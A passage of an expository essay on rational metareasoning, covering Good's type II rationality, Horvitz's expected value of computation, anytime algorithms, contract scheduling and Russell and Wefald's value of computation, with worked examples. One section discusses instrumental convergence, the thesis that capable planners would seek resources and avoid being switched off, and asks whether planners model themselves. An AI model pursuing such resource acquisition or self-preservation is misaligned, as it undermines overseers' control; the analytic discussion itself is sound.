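# Rational metareasoning: how planners decide what to compute, and whether this gives them a model of themselves

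## What it means for a planner to reason about its own computation

Rational metareasoning is a theory, from artificial intelligence and cognitive science, of how an agent with limited time should choose what to think about and when to stop thinking. The agent compares the time and effort each step of thought would take with the benefit it expects from that step. Researchers developed the theory mostly for programs that play games or act under time pressure. Psychologists then used it to explain how people ration mental effort, and *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to language models.

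### Planners, and why they cannot look at everything

A planner is a program that has a model of the available actions and their effects, a goal or a utility function that scores outcomes, and a search procedure that uses both to find a plan. For example, a van driver with fifteen parcels to deliver might use a route planner on their phone. Its model is a map with travel times. Its utility function scores a route by how soon the driver delivers the last parcel. Its search tries different orders of stops and returns the best one it has found. The planner already has a decent route, and it could search for ten more seconds while the driver waits with the engine running.

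Checking every possible route takes too long when there are many stops. Fifteen stops can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, which would take fifteen days to check at a million orders a second. Twenty stops would take some 77,000 years. Good algorithms rule out most orders without examining them, and they find a plain shortest path between two points very quickly. But the problem becomes much larger again when traffic varies or customers may be out. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, observe that almost all realistic problems of this kind are too hard to solve exactly, so programs simulate a limited number of possible futures and settle for a choice that is probably close to the best. In chess, the standard example, a program that searched until it had proved which move was best would eventually find it, but Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal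 Agents*, estimate that this might take 10^50 times too long.

Traffic also makes the outcome of any route uncertain, so the planner needs a way to compare gambles. The standard one is expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, a prospect P with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the value

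V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

where u is the utility function. Suppose the ring road gets the round done in 100 minutes three times out of four, and in 140 minutes when it jams, while the way through town always takes 114. If utility is simply minus the number of minutes, the ring road is worth −110 and the town −114. The planner should return the ring road.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to apply it. Leonard Savage, one of the statisticians behind modern expected utility theory, raised this problem in 1967, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. Rational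 metareasoning is one such attempt. It aims for what the statistician I. J. Good called "type II rationality", which means maximising expected utility with the cost of deliberation included.

### Object level and metalevel

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) separates two questions, "what should I do?" and "how should I decide what to do?". Object-level reasoning works on the problem itself. In the van, it adds a stop to a half-built route or estimates how slow the ring road will be at half past eight. Metalevel reasoning, or metareasoning, chooses which of those steps to run next, or ends the search and releases the route. It counts as rational when it weighs the expected benefit of a step against the time and computing power it uses.

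Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, a short manifesto for a workshop in Chicago, put a ground level underneath these two, where the van actually moves. In their picture the object level controls the ground level and the metalevel controls the object level, and information about what happened flows back up at each stage. (Usage varies a little. When Hay and colleagues write of the object-level decision, they mean the choice of the real-world action.)

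The metalevel must decide what to compute as well as when to stop. Suppose every good route crosses the same bridge. A better estimate of the delay on the bridge would make the predicted arrival time more accurate, but it wouldn't change which route is best, so the planner would do better to spend the time estimating the delay on the ring road. Chess shows how valuable this selectivity can be. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5, evaluated 200 million positions a second, while Callaway and colleagues put Kasparov's rate at three. Even if that figure is too low, Kasparov was choosing which positions to evaluate far better than the machine was.

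Metareasoning can be quite ordinary, so it is fair to ask how much the word adds. *Review of Metareasoning*, which reviews the book that grew out of the Chicago workshop, discusses the chess machine Deep Thought. The machine used selective deepening, which picks out particular positions in the game tree for a longer look. This fits Cox and Raja's scheme exactly: the moves on the board are the ground level, the evaluation of the tree is the object level, and the decision to look deeper is the metalevel. A query optimiser, the part of a database system that works out the most efficient way to answer a query, fits more loosely. Yet hardly anyone calls these things metareasoning, and the reviewer asks what sets them apart from the systems in the book. The same question applies whenever someone describes a program as reasoning "about itself", since that phrase can also cover a query optimiser.

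### A computation as an internal action

In his doctoral thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, Doyle (1980) proposed treating reasoning as a kind of action, so that a program could reason about what to infer as well as what else to do. Rational metareasoning rests on the same idea. A search step is an action that has consequences, and taking it can be a good or bad choice for the planner.

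Unlike turning left, which moves the van, a search step has no effect outside the computer. It takes time and changes the planner's beliefs, in the limited sense of its current estimates of how good each route is. Callaway and colleagues define computations as having no external effects, so each one earns only a negative reward, and the planner collects a reward from the world only when it stops deliberating and acts. Computation can therefore increase the total reward only by improving the planner's eventual choice of action.

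*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes external information from internal information, which comes from thinking. If the phone queries a traffic server about the ring road, the reply is external information. If the phone works out from the map it already holds that delivering parcel nine before parcel four saves two minutes, the result is internal information. The phone's data already implied that result, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have had it from the start.

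Simulating an action also has different consequences from performing it. Hay and colleagues use this difference to criticize a popular family of search methods, which choose what to simulate by rules designed for a gambler facing a row of slot machines. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, but a planner that simulates driving down a flooded lane uses only a few milliseconds, about as many as it would for a dry one. Rules made for the gambler therefore steer the planner away from unpromising options more than they should. They also don't specify when to stop simulating and act, which the planner needs to decide.

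The assumption that computation has no external effects is an idealisation. A phone running a long search gets warm and drains its battery. The formal models combine all such effects into one number, the cost of the computation. This does no harm for most engineering purposes, but it means that the planner reasons about these physical facts about the machine only through that number.

### What a second costs

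How long the planner should search depends on how the delay affects the driver. Russell and Subramanian define three cases. With a fixed deadline, an answer is worth the same at any time before the deadline and nothing after it. If the driver needs ten seconds to put on a seat belt and set the mirror, the planner can search for those ten seconds without loss. With a fixed time cost, each second of delay reduces utility by the same amount, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting. They note that this can only be an approximation, since nobody can lose utility at a steady rate forever. With a stochastic deadline, the planner does not know when time will run out. The driver may pull away at any moment, with or without a warning such as the release of the handbrake.

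They represent deadlines mainly in the utility function, not in the environment. Nine o'clock is a deadline because a delivery after nine is worth nothing to the customer, even though nothing physical happens to the parcels at that time.

Suppose that each second of waiting delays the last parcel by a second, and that on similar rounds in the past, ten more seconds of search at this stage found a better order one time in five, saving four minutes on average when it did. The expected saving is 48 seconds and the delay is 10, so the planner should keep searching. A minute later, no easy improvements remain. Another ten seconds of search now finds a better order one time in fifty and saves only a minute when it does, so the expected saving is 1.2 seconds. Considering only those ten seconds, the planner should release the route. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald named this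 net gain, the expected saving minus the delay, the value of computation.

The calculation changes if the driver can set off before the phone finishes planning. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* measures performance by the total time from a request to its fulfilment. A*, a standard search algorithm, finishes planning before execution begins, so its total is planning time plus execution time. A planner that keeps searching while the vehicle moves may take a longer route and still finish sooner. If all the good routes begin with the same two miles, the driver should set off now and let the phone search on the way.

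### Choosing a plan, choosing a computation, changing the machine

People who discuss "self-improving" or "self-aware" planners often confuse three different choices. A delivery planner chooses a plan when it picks the ring road over the route through town, and the van then takes the ring road. It chooses a computation when it spends the next second on the ring road's traffic rather than on the order of parcels four and nine, which gives it a revised estimate. Changing the machine, with a faster phone, more memory or a rented server, changes the speed or memory available to every later search.

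Metareasoning usually means choosing which computations to run on a fixed machine. Russell and Subramanian define an architecture as a fixed interpreter that takes a program, the program's internal state and the latest input, runs for one time step, and produces a new state and an action. The designer then looks for the program that does best on that interpreter. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) explains that a machine has finite speed and memory, so only a finite set of programs can run on it, and one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, does better than the rest.

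Griffiths (2020) notes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that computer scientists who are short of time often add computing power, which people can't do because each has one brain of fixed capacity. But the engineer normally makes that choice, not the planner. In Hay and colleagues' decision problem, the designer specifies in advance which computations are possible and the penalty for each. The planner can choose from these computations or stop, but it can't add new ones or reduce the penalties.

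A planner could choose to rent a server if its model of the world contained servers and money. Renting would then be an action like turning left, and the planner would find it by ordinary object-level search.

### Two ways for a planner to represent itself

That possibility matters because of instrumental convergence, a thesis about advanced AI. It holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. The best-known versions of the argument are by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Most goals are easier to reach with more computing power, money or energy, and an agent can do nothing more for any of its goals once it is switched off. So a capable planner built to deliver parcels and one built to prove theorems could both plan to acquire hardware and stay switched on.

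A metareasoning planner does represent something about itself. Is it the something that this argument needs?

A planner can use two kinds of representation to reason about its computation. One is a performance model, which estimates what its computations will yield and what resources they will use. The "one time in five" and "four minutes" in the van example are part of this model. Cox and Raja describe how a system can get such figures by recording how its decision algorithms perform and building a profile of each. A planner needs only a clock and a profile to decide whether to act now or keep planning, and Cox and Raja point out that this basic decision requires no perception of the outside world.

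The other is a self-model in the world model, which represents the planner itself as something its actions can change. For the route planner, this would mean that the map includes the phone and whatever can happen to it. Cox and Raja treat models of self as a separate theme, and in 2008 they thought that few researchers had tried to build a comprehensive one. Their example is a robot footballer that notices it is good at planning but getting weak at passing, and so aspires to become a coach. To pursue that goal, the robot has to represent itself as a player whose future could go differently, which a profile of its search times doesn't do.

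Perlis (2008), in *There's no me in meta*, the keynote address at the same workshop, illustrates the distinction with a story from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person with the leaking bag, and then realises that he is that person. In Perlis's robot version, robot 17 hears that robot 17 is leaking oil. To do anything about the leak, it must know that it is robot 17. Perlis expects that knowledge to matter for survival, among other things.

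To Perlis, there seems to be no "me" in ordinary self-monitoring systems, in which one level monitors another. If one part of a system monitors another without any self-reference, the parts are in effect two separate systems passing information. The van example supports this. If the metalevel ran on a second phone, monitored the first phone's search and signaled when to stop, the same performance model would work unchanged. But Perlis leaves open the possibility of a system that does refer to itself, imagining a process that concludes that it is taking too long and must stop, along with the reasoning that led to this conclusion. He thought such a system would have a computational advantage, but said that his own group had not yet built one or tried very hard to.

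Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the phone's battery is at three per cent. One planner responds by penalizing each second of search more heavily, which adds one more number to its performance model. Another has the phone and the charger in the glovebox on its map, and "ask the driver to plug in the phone" on its list of actions. Both may cut the search short, but only the second can come up with a plan to keep the phone on.

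## When to stop thinking: from Good to anytime algorithms, 1952–2002

The van's planner has to decide what to compute and when to stop. Most of the early work dealt with stopping, which is the easier problem because at any moment the metalevel can only continue the search or end it and act.

### Satisficing and type II rationality

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described how people choose when they cannot examine every option. They set an aspiration level, a standard that counts as good enough, and take the first option that meets it. Simon soon named this satisficing. A van driver, for example, might decide before looking that any round under two hours will do. The rule is easy to apply because the driver doesn't have to estimate what further searching would turn up. But how well it works depends on where he sets the limit. He searches all morning if no route meets it, and may leave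 with a poor route if almost every one does. Simon allowed for this by letting aspiration levels fall when a search goes badly and rise when it goes well.

A planner can instead calculate the level if it knows the penalty for each try and the distribution of route quality. Suppose each try finds a route with quality equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and carries a penalty of 0.02 on the same scale. If the best route so far has quality a, another try has probability 1 − a of finding a better one, which will be better by (1 − a)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − a)²/2, which equals the penalty when a = 0.8, so the planner should accept the first route of quality 0.8 or better. It behaves like a satisficer, but its standard follows from the penalty for searching. If that penalty doubled, the standard would drop to about 0.72.

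I. J. Good had already stated the general principle, which he called type II rationality. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces it to a 1952 paper in which Good contrasted it with type I rationality, which obeys the axioms of decision theory however much reasoning that takes. Simon's position was similar. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) quotes his 1958 description of the aim as the "least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs".

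Good applied the principle to chess in his 1968 paper "A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess", which Horvitz and colleagues credit with introducing decision-theoretic metareasoning to hard problems in machine intelligence. A program that followed the principle would search further where doing so could plausibly change its move, rather than searching every line of play to the same depth. It would move once the expected improvement no longer justified the time. To do this, the program must predict how further search would affect its choice.

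### The expected value of computation

Eric Horvitz, who worked on medical decision systems at Stanford, turned the principle into a formula in the late 1980s. He and his colleagues define the expected value of computation (EVC) as the net change in utility that a machine should expect from spending some further amount of time or memory:

EVC = Σ p(v′ | r′) · u(v′, r′) − u(v, r)

Here v describes the current result and r the resources used so far, while v′ and r′ describe them after more computation. The sum runs over the possible values of v′ because the new result is uncertain in advance. Often the utility splits into a value for the result and a cost for the resources. EVC is then the expected gain in value minus the extra cost, as in the van example.

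Horvitz's project, Protos, applied the formula to a hypothetical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure, and the program has to recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she has respiratory failure and doctors do not treat her immediately, she runs a high risk of cardiac arrest. If they ventilate her needlessly, weaning her off the machine may take a long time, and she may catch pneumonia in the meantime.

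Let B be the benefit of ventilating a patient who is in failure, and D the harm of ventilating one who is not. If p is the probability of failure, ventilation is the better choice when pB is greater than (1 − p)D. The recommendation therefore changes at the threshold

p* = D / (B + D)

If B is three times D, the threshold is 0.25.

The program calculates p from a belief network, a graph of medical variables and the probabilities that link them. Exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Horvitz and colleagues used an approximate method, bounded conditioning, which splits the calculation into many simple subproblems and starts with those that should contribute most. At every stage it gives upper and lower bounds on p, which tighten as it works.

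The metalevel reasons about that final probability, which Horvitz and colleagues call φ: the number the program would compute if it had time to finish. Until then the program has only a probability distribution over φ, and if it must act immediately it should use the mean. Take D = 1 and B = 3, and suppose φ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the program recommends the ventilator, for an expected gain of 1 over leaving the patient alone. If it could finish the calculation instantly, it would advise against the ventilator whenever φ came out below 0.25, and the expected gain would rise to 1.125. They call the difference, 0.125, the expected value of perfect computation.

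Now suppose the bounds have narrowed to 0.3 and 0.8. The program is still very uncertain about φ, but every value in that range favours the ventilator, so more computation can't change the decision and has no value, even before counting the time it takes.

Real inference takes time, and the patient gets worse while the program runs. In the model, the benefit of treating respiratory failure decays with delay until treatment is no better than doing nothing. Delay also raises the threshold, because B shrinks while D stays the same. The program computes for a short interval, recalculates the EVC and repeats. It acts when no amount of further computation has a positive EVC.

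Horvitz and colleagues tried this on a network of 37 variables that describes the physiology of intensive-care patients. They split one calculation into 144 subproblems that took about 12 seconds each on a 17 MHz computer, or nearly half an hour in total. In a typical run, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, to 0.5 and then, after 72 seconds, to about 0.25. With sample evidence and assumed utilities, the calculation could cross the decision threshold well before it was complete, and the program could obtain a large fraction of the value of perfect computation early. The results, which they describe as preliminary, are evidence that stopping early can lose little of that value, but the experiments didn't test whether patients would do better.

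Protos needs very little information about itself for this, just the 36-second figure or, more generally, the rate at which its bounds converge. Horvitz and colleagues got the figure by running the method beforehand and recording its progress. They suggested that a system could refine such figures in its idle time by simulating plausible cases and storing how each inference method performed.

### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

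The Protos approach works only if the inference method can give a useful answer whenever the program stops it. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, at Brown University, named such methods anytime algorithms. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy 1988) describes a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time available varies from object to object. A conventional classifier that needs four seconds gives no answer if the robot has only three, and if the robot has ten, it can't use the extra time to improve its answer.

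An anytime algorithm, in their definition, is one that a scheduler can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that returns some answer whenever it stops, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way as it runs. Many existing methods, including iterative approximation in numerical analysis and some forms of heuristic search, already fitted this definition or needed little adaptation. According to Hansen and Zilberstein, Horvitz had developed an essentially identical model under the name "flexible computation".

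Dean and Boddy describe each algorithm by its performance profile, a curve that shows how good its answer should be after any running time. The conventional classifier's profile is a single step, because it gives no answer until four seconds and then one of fixed quality. Other profiles rise in a straight line, with or without a ceiling. The most useful profiles have diminishing returns, where each extra second improves the answer by no more than the second before it.

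When returns diminish, a robot can divide its thinking time among several problems by a simple procedure that Dean and Boddy call deliberation scheduling. Suppose object A reaches the end of the belt in three seconds and object B in five. After A has gone, the robot can think only about B, so the procedure starts from the end and gives the last two seconds to B. It then cuts the first three seconds into small slices and gives each slice to whichever object would gain more from it. Since B already has two seconds reserved, another slice for B adds relatively little, and A tends to get more of the early time. Dean and Boddy ignore the running time of the procedure itself because they consider it negligible when there are few objects. Later theorists paid more attention to this running time.

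The robot also needs the curves. In *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (1989), Boddy and Dean show where they might come from, using a robot courier that delivers parcels in Manhattan. The courier has two anytime algorithms, one to improve the order of its stops and one to plan the path from each stop to the next. To measure them, Boddy and Dean generated random grids in which one location in five was blocked. A robot that went around obstacles as it met them took about three times as long as the distance alone would require. With a fully planned path, it travelled about 1.07 times the distance. The time saved rose linearly with planning time until the path was complete.

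The courier can plan later paths while it travels along earlier ones, so some of its planning adds no delay. For a fixed order of stops, the best schedule is again found by working backwards from the last path. When planning saves very little for the time it takes, the courier should plan only the last path, and only while it is moving between other stops.

Boddy and Dean used statistics because they could not know exactly how a planning algorithm would behave on a problem without running it. Their schedules are optimal in expectation for grids like the ones they sampled. If the same courier worked in a city with far more closed streets, its curves would be wrong, and the scheduling procedure has no step for detecting the error.

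### Where to stop on the curve

With a profile and a cost of time, the stopping problem becomes a short calculation. Suppose a planner's expected quality after t seconds is

Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10)

and each second costs 0.02 on the same scale. The net value is Q(t) − 0.02t. Quality rises at the rate e^(−t/10)/10, which is 0.1 per second at the start and falls steadily. The planner should stop when this rate has dropped to the cost of a second, that is, when e^(−t/10) = 0.2. This happens at t = 10 ln 5, or about 16.1 seconds.

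| Seconds of search | Expected quality | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 16.1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

After 50 seconds the answer is nearly perfect, but if a random action is worth zero, the planner would have done slightly better to act at random at the start. If time cost twice as much, the planner should stop after 9.2 seconds, at quality 0.6. If time cost 0.1 per second or more, it should not search at all.

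The planner can tolerate some error in its profile because net value changes slowly near the best stopping time. If quality follows 1 − e^(−t/12) but the planner still uses 10 instead of 12, it stops about a second too early and loses roughly 0.001 in net value. A profile with the wrong shape does more harm. The rule compares only the next moment's gain in quality with the loss from waiting that moment, so if quality stays flat for a few seconds and then climbs steeply, the planner stops before the climb.

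### When someone else sets the deadline

The planner in this example chooses when to stop. Often a planner can't, because the driver pulls away or the object reaches the end of the belt. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, call an algorithm interruptible if it can return an answer at any moment after it starts. A contract algorithm also gives better answers with more time, but it needs the total running time in advance. A route planner that divides the city into squares and solves the simplified map exactly is a contract algorithm. It uses the total time to choose the size of the squares, and it may have no answer if someone stops it halfway.

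Interruptible algorithms are more convenient to use, but contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) shows how to convert a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The system runs the algorithm with a contract of 1 second, then restarts it with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. When interrupted, it returns the result of the last contract it completed.

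This wastes time on short contracts whose results the system later replaces, and on the last contract, which the interruption cuts off. The waste has a limit. The first n contracts take 1 + 2 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 seconds in total. Suppose the interruption comes at time t, after contract n has finished and no later than the end of contract n + 1. The longest completed contract then has length 2^(n−1). The interruption came no later than 2^(n+1) − 1 seconds, and

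2^(n+1) − 1 < 4 · 2^(n−1)

so the completed contract is always longer than t/4. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract ends. At 15 seconds, when the 8-second contract is about to finish, the system has only the result of the 4-second one, and the ratio is 3.75. At 1,023 seconds it is 3.996.

By time t, a machine four times as fast running the same schedule has done as much work as the original machine would do in 4t seconds, so it has completed a contract that would take the original more than t seconds. By assumption, more time never makes a contract algorithm's expected answer worse, so the faster machine's expected answer is at least as good as the one the original would have given if it had been given the deadline at the start. This guarantee holds only after the first contract has finished, because before then there is no answer to return.

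Doubling is the best choice among fixed multipliers. If each contract is r times as long as the last, the worst-case ratio approaches r²/(r − 1). This reaches its minimum of 4 at r = 2, and is 4.5 at both r = 1.5 and r = 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no other sequence does better on one processor.

A short version of the proof follows from the more general argument of Bernstein and colleagues. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times at which successive contracts finish, and assume each contract is longer than the one before, since a shorter one would add nothing. Just before contract k + 1 finishes, the best available result comes from contract k, whose length is T_k − T_(k−1). A schedule that guarantees a ratio R must therefore satisfy

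T_(k+1) ≤ R · (T_k − T_(k−1))

Dividing both sides by T_k gives g_(k+1) ≤ R(1 − 1/g_k), where g_k is the growth factor T_k / T_(k−1). For any positive g, 1 − 1/g is at most g/4, because (g − 2)² cannot be negative. So g_(k+1) ≤ (R/4) · g_k. If R were less than 4, the growth factors would shrink by at least a fixed proportion at every step and eventually fall below 1. That is impossible, because each contract finishes later than the one before it, which makes every growth factor greater than 1.

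More processors reduce the loss. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best ratio is about 2.6 with two processors and approaches 1 as the number grows.

The conversion needs little self-knowledge, because the system can follow the doubling schedule with a clock and no performance profile, provided that longer contracts do not give worse answers. If it also has the profile and a probability distribution over deadlines, it can choose the sequence of contracts that maximises the expected quality at the deadline.

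### Dividing one budget among several modules

Most planners contain more than one algorithm. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) gives the example of an automated repair system that diagnoses a fault and then works out a treatment. If each module is an anytime algorithm, the available time has to be split between them. Zilberstein's solution is a compiler that takes the modules' performance profiles, calculates the best split for every total time budget, and produces a profile for the complete system.

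In his simplest case the two modules have the profiles 1 − e^(−λ₁t) and 1 − e^(−λ₂t), and the quality of the whole is the sum of the two. Suppose the first module gets x seconds out of t. The split is best when one more second would add the same amount to either module:

λ₁ e^(−λ₁x) = λ₂ e^(−λ₂(t−x))

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

If diagnosis is the slower module (λ₁ = 0.1) and treatment the faster one (λ₂ = 0.2), then with a budget of 5 seconds, diagnosis should get about 1 second and treatment 4. With 20 seconds, diagnosis should get 11 and treatment 9, because treatment's rapid early improvement has slowed by then. Below about 3.5 seconds, the formula gives diagnosis a negative time, so treatment should get the whole budget.

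That last result shows the limits of adding qualities, since a treatment without a diagnosis is unlikely to repair anything. For real systems, Zilberstein uses conditional performance profiles, which give a module's expected output quality for each combination of running time and input quality. Treatment then has a separate curve for each quality of diagnosis.

Zilberstein reports that finding the best split is NP-complete in general, so compiling a whole program at once may be practical only when the program is small. His alternative, local compilation, works up through the program, combining each module only with those that feed it directly. The result is still optimal if better input never leads to worse output and no module's result feeds two others. If the number of inputs per module is also limited, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the program. When two modules share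 an input, the system cannot budget for them separately, so Zilberstein uses approximations.

The compiled system has more information about its own workings than Protos or the courier does, because its profiles describe how its parts depend on one another. But the compiler works through these dependencies before the system starts. In the simplest version, the running system only looks up how to split its time budget among the parts and follows that split.

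### Checking progress when checking costs time

A split or stopping time fixed in advance relies on average behaviour, but in a particular run the search may find a good answer early or stall. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore give the metalevel a dynamic performance profile, a table of the probabilities Pr(q′ | q, Δt) that an answer of current quality q will reach quality q′ if the algorithm runs for a further time Δt. The metalevel can then check the current answer and revise its forecast.

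A simple way to use the table is the single-step, or myopic, rule, which compares stopping now with running for exactly one more step and then stopping. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the rule is optimal if the comparison itself takes negligible time and if, once another step is not worth the time it takes, no later step would be either. The second condition holds if returns diminish and the cost of time does not fall. They also note that the rule can stop too early with Protos's bounded conditioning method, whose expected improvement may be flat in the near term and substantial later.

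Suppose a planner has an answer of quality 0.2, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The next step won't improve the answer, but the one after it will raise the quality to 0.9. A planner using the myopic rule stops because one more step would lose 0.1, even though two steps would gain a net 0.5.

Hansen and Zilberstein avoid this by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the latest possible stopping time. Let U(q, t) be the utility of acting at time t on an answer of quality q. The value of being in that position is the better of stopping and continuing:

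V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · V(q′, t + Δt) }

In the example, stopping after two steps is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. After one step, continuing is therefore worth 0.7 and stopping 0.1. At the start, continuing is worth 0.7 and stopping 0.2, so the planner continues. A computer can do this calculation beforehand and store the decisions in a table. At run time, the metalevel uses the current quality and time to look up whether to stop.

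Finding out the current quality of an answer may require computation. Hansen and Zilberstein subtract a fixed penalty C for each check. Their method chooses how long to run before the next decision point and whether to check there or stop. Suppose a planner has an answer of quality 0.4. Each step has a 30 per cent chance of finding an answer of quality 0.9, the best available, and carries a penalty of 0.05. If checks carry no penalty, the planner should check after every step and stop once it has the better answer, for an expected gain of 0.33. If the penalty for a check is 0.03, it should check after every second step, and the expected gain falls to about 0.25. If the penalty is 0.1, it should run for four steps and stop without checking, for an expected gain of about 0.18.

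A planner of this kind needs a table of how its own search tends to progress from each level of quality, and a figure for the utility lost to each check. Like the earlier curves, the table comes from statistics on past runs. Hansen and Zilberstein assume that the current quality is enough to predict further progress and that the planner can observe it, but they point out that neither is always true. In a route problem, the length of the current route is easy to measure, but a length of 250 may be optimal for one set of stops and terrible for another whose best route has length 100. The ratio of the current length to the shortest possible length would better indicate how much improvement remains, but the planner can't calculate it without knowing the length of the best route, which it is still searching for. In practice, it has to use an estimate or a bound.

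## Russell and Wefald's value of computation, 1988–1991

The stopping rules of Horvitz, Boddy and Dean treat a search as a single process whose answer improves at some average rate. But a planner can usually choose among many next steps, some far more useful than others. A few seconds into planning the van's round, the phone could refine its estimate of the delay on the ring road, try parcel nine before parcel four, or work out where the driver can park at the last stop. A performance profile predicts how much another second of search will help on average, but not which of these steps would help most.

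Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald assigned a value to each computational step. The Chessprogramming wiki dates MGSS, their first game-playing version, to a 1988 Berkeley technical report. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) defines the value of a search step as a real utility, on the same scale as the results of actions in the world, whereas earlier measures had used proxies. Russell and Wefald published the general theory in 1991, in *Principles of Metareasoning* and their book *Do the Right Thing*. Horvitz's expected value of computation also weighs benefit against cost, but Protos used it mainly to decide how long to run one inference method.

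### Deriving the value of a computation

Let a be the action that the planner currently rates best. If it runs a computation S first, it will then take whichever action it rates best at that point, which we can call a_S. The computation is worth

V(S) = U(a_S, taken after S) − U(a, taken now)

Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of the book's third chapter, shows how this splits into two parts. If a delay does the same harm whichever action follows it, and the harm depends only on how long S takes, then

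V(S) = [U(a_S) − U(a)] − TC(|S|)

where |S| is the duration of S and TC is the cost of time. The part in brackets is the benefit. When a_S is the same action as a, the benefit is zero and the planner has only lost time, so a computation can pay for itself only if it might change the chosen action.

The split is an approximation. If traffic builds up on the ring road from half past eight, a minute's delay at 8.29 reduces the value of the ring-road route more than that of the route through town, and a single cost of time for both routes can't represent the difference.

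In principle, the planner can now keep running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then act. But it can't calculate U(a_S) without running S, so it has to use an expectation.

Take a computation that bears on one rival action only. Let α be the estimated utility of the current best action, and let p(x) be the probability density of the rival's estimate after the computation. If the new estimate x is below α, the planner keeps its first choice and gains nothing. If x is above α, it switches and gains x − α. The expected benefit is therefore

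E[benefit] = ∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, for x from α to ∞

A computation can also change the estimated value of the current best action. This helps if the new estimate, x, falls below β, the value of the second-best action. The expected benefit is the integral of (β − x) p(x) for x below β, where p is the probability density of x.

As Frank points out in *Rational partial state-graph search*, a survey of this work, the density p is a distribution over the program's estimate after the computation, not over the true value. The phone's estimate for the route through town may be off by fifteen minutes either way. But if checking one junction could shift that estimate by two minutes at most, the spread of p is about two minutes, and the check can't make the route look faster than one it currently trails by five minutes.

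### A worked example

Say the best move in a game is worth 10 and a rival is worth 8. One more computation would leave the rival's estimate normally distributed with mean 8 and standard deviation 3. (The mean has to match the current estimate. If the program expected the estimate to rise to 9 on average, it should already be using 9.) For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral becomes

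E[benefit] = σ · [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where z = (α − μ)/σ

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. With z = 2/3, the expected benefit is 3 × (0.319 − 0.168), about 0.45. The rival overtakes the best move about one time in four, by 1.8 on average when it does. The program should run the computation if the time it takes lowers utility by 0.3, for a net value of 0.15, but not if it lowers utility by 0.5.

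The expected benefit depends heavily on how far the estimate could move:

| Rival's estimate now | Standard deviation of the new estimate | Chance of overtaking a best move worth 10 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 8 | 3 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 8 | 5 | 34% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 3 | 5% | 0.06 |

A rival move that trails by 2 but whose estimate could change a lot is more worth examining than one that trails by 1 and whose estimate is unlikely to change much. Examining the best move itself can be just as useful. If its estimate after the computation would have mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and the second-best move is worth 8, the expected benefit is again 0.45, because the gap between the moves and the standard deviation are the same as before.

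This calculation does not refer to chess, Othello or vans. Russell and Wefald regard metareasoning as domain-independent, according to *Limited Rationality*, Furcy's (1999) summary of the book's opening chapter, because the metalevel needs the expected utilities of the possible actions but not what the actions are. Metareasoning does rely on some computations being predictably more useful than others. If every step had the same p, the metalevel would have no basis for choosing between them.

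### Valuing each step as if it were the last

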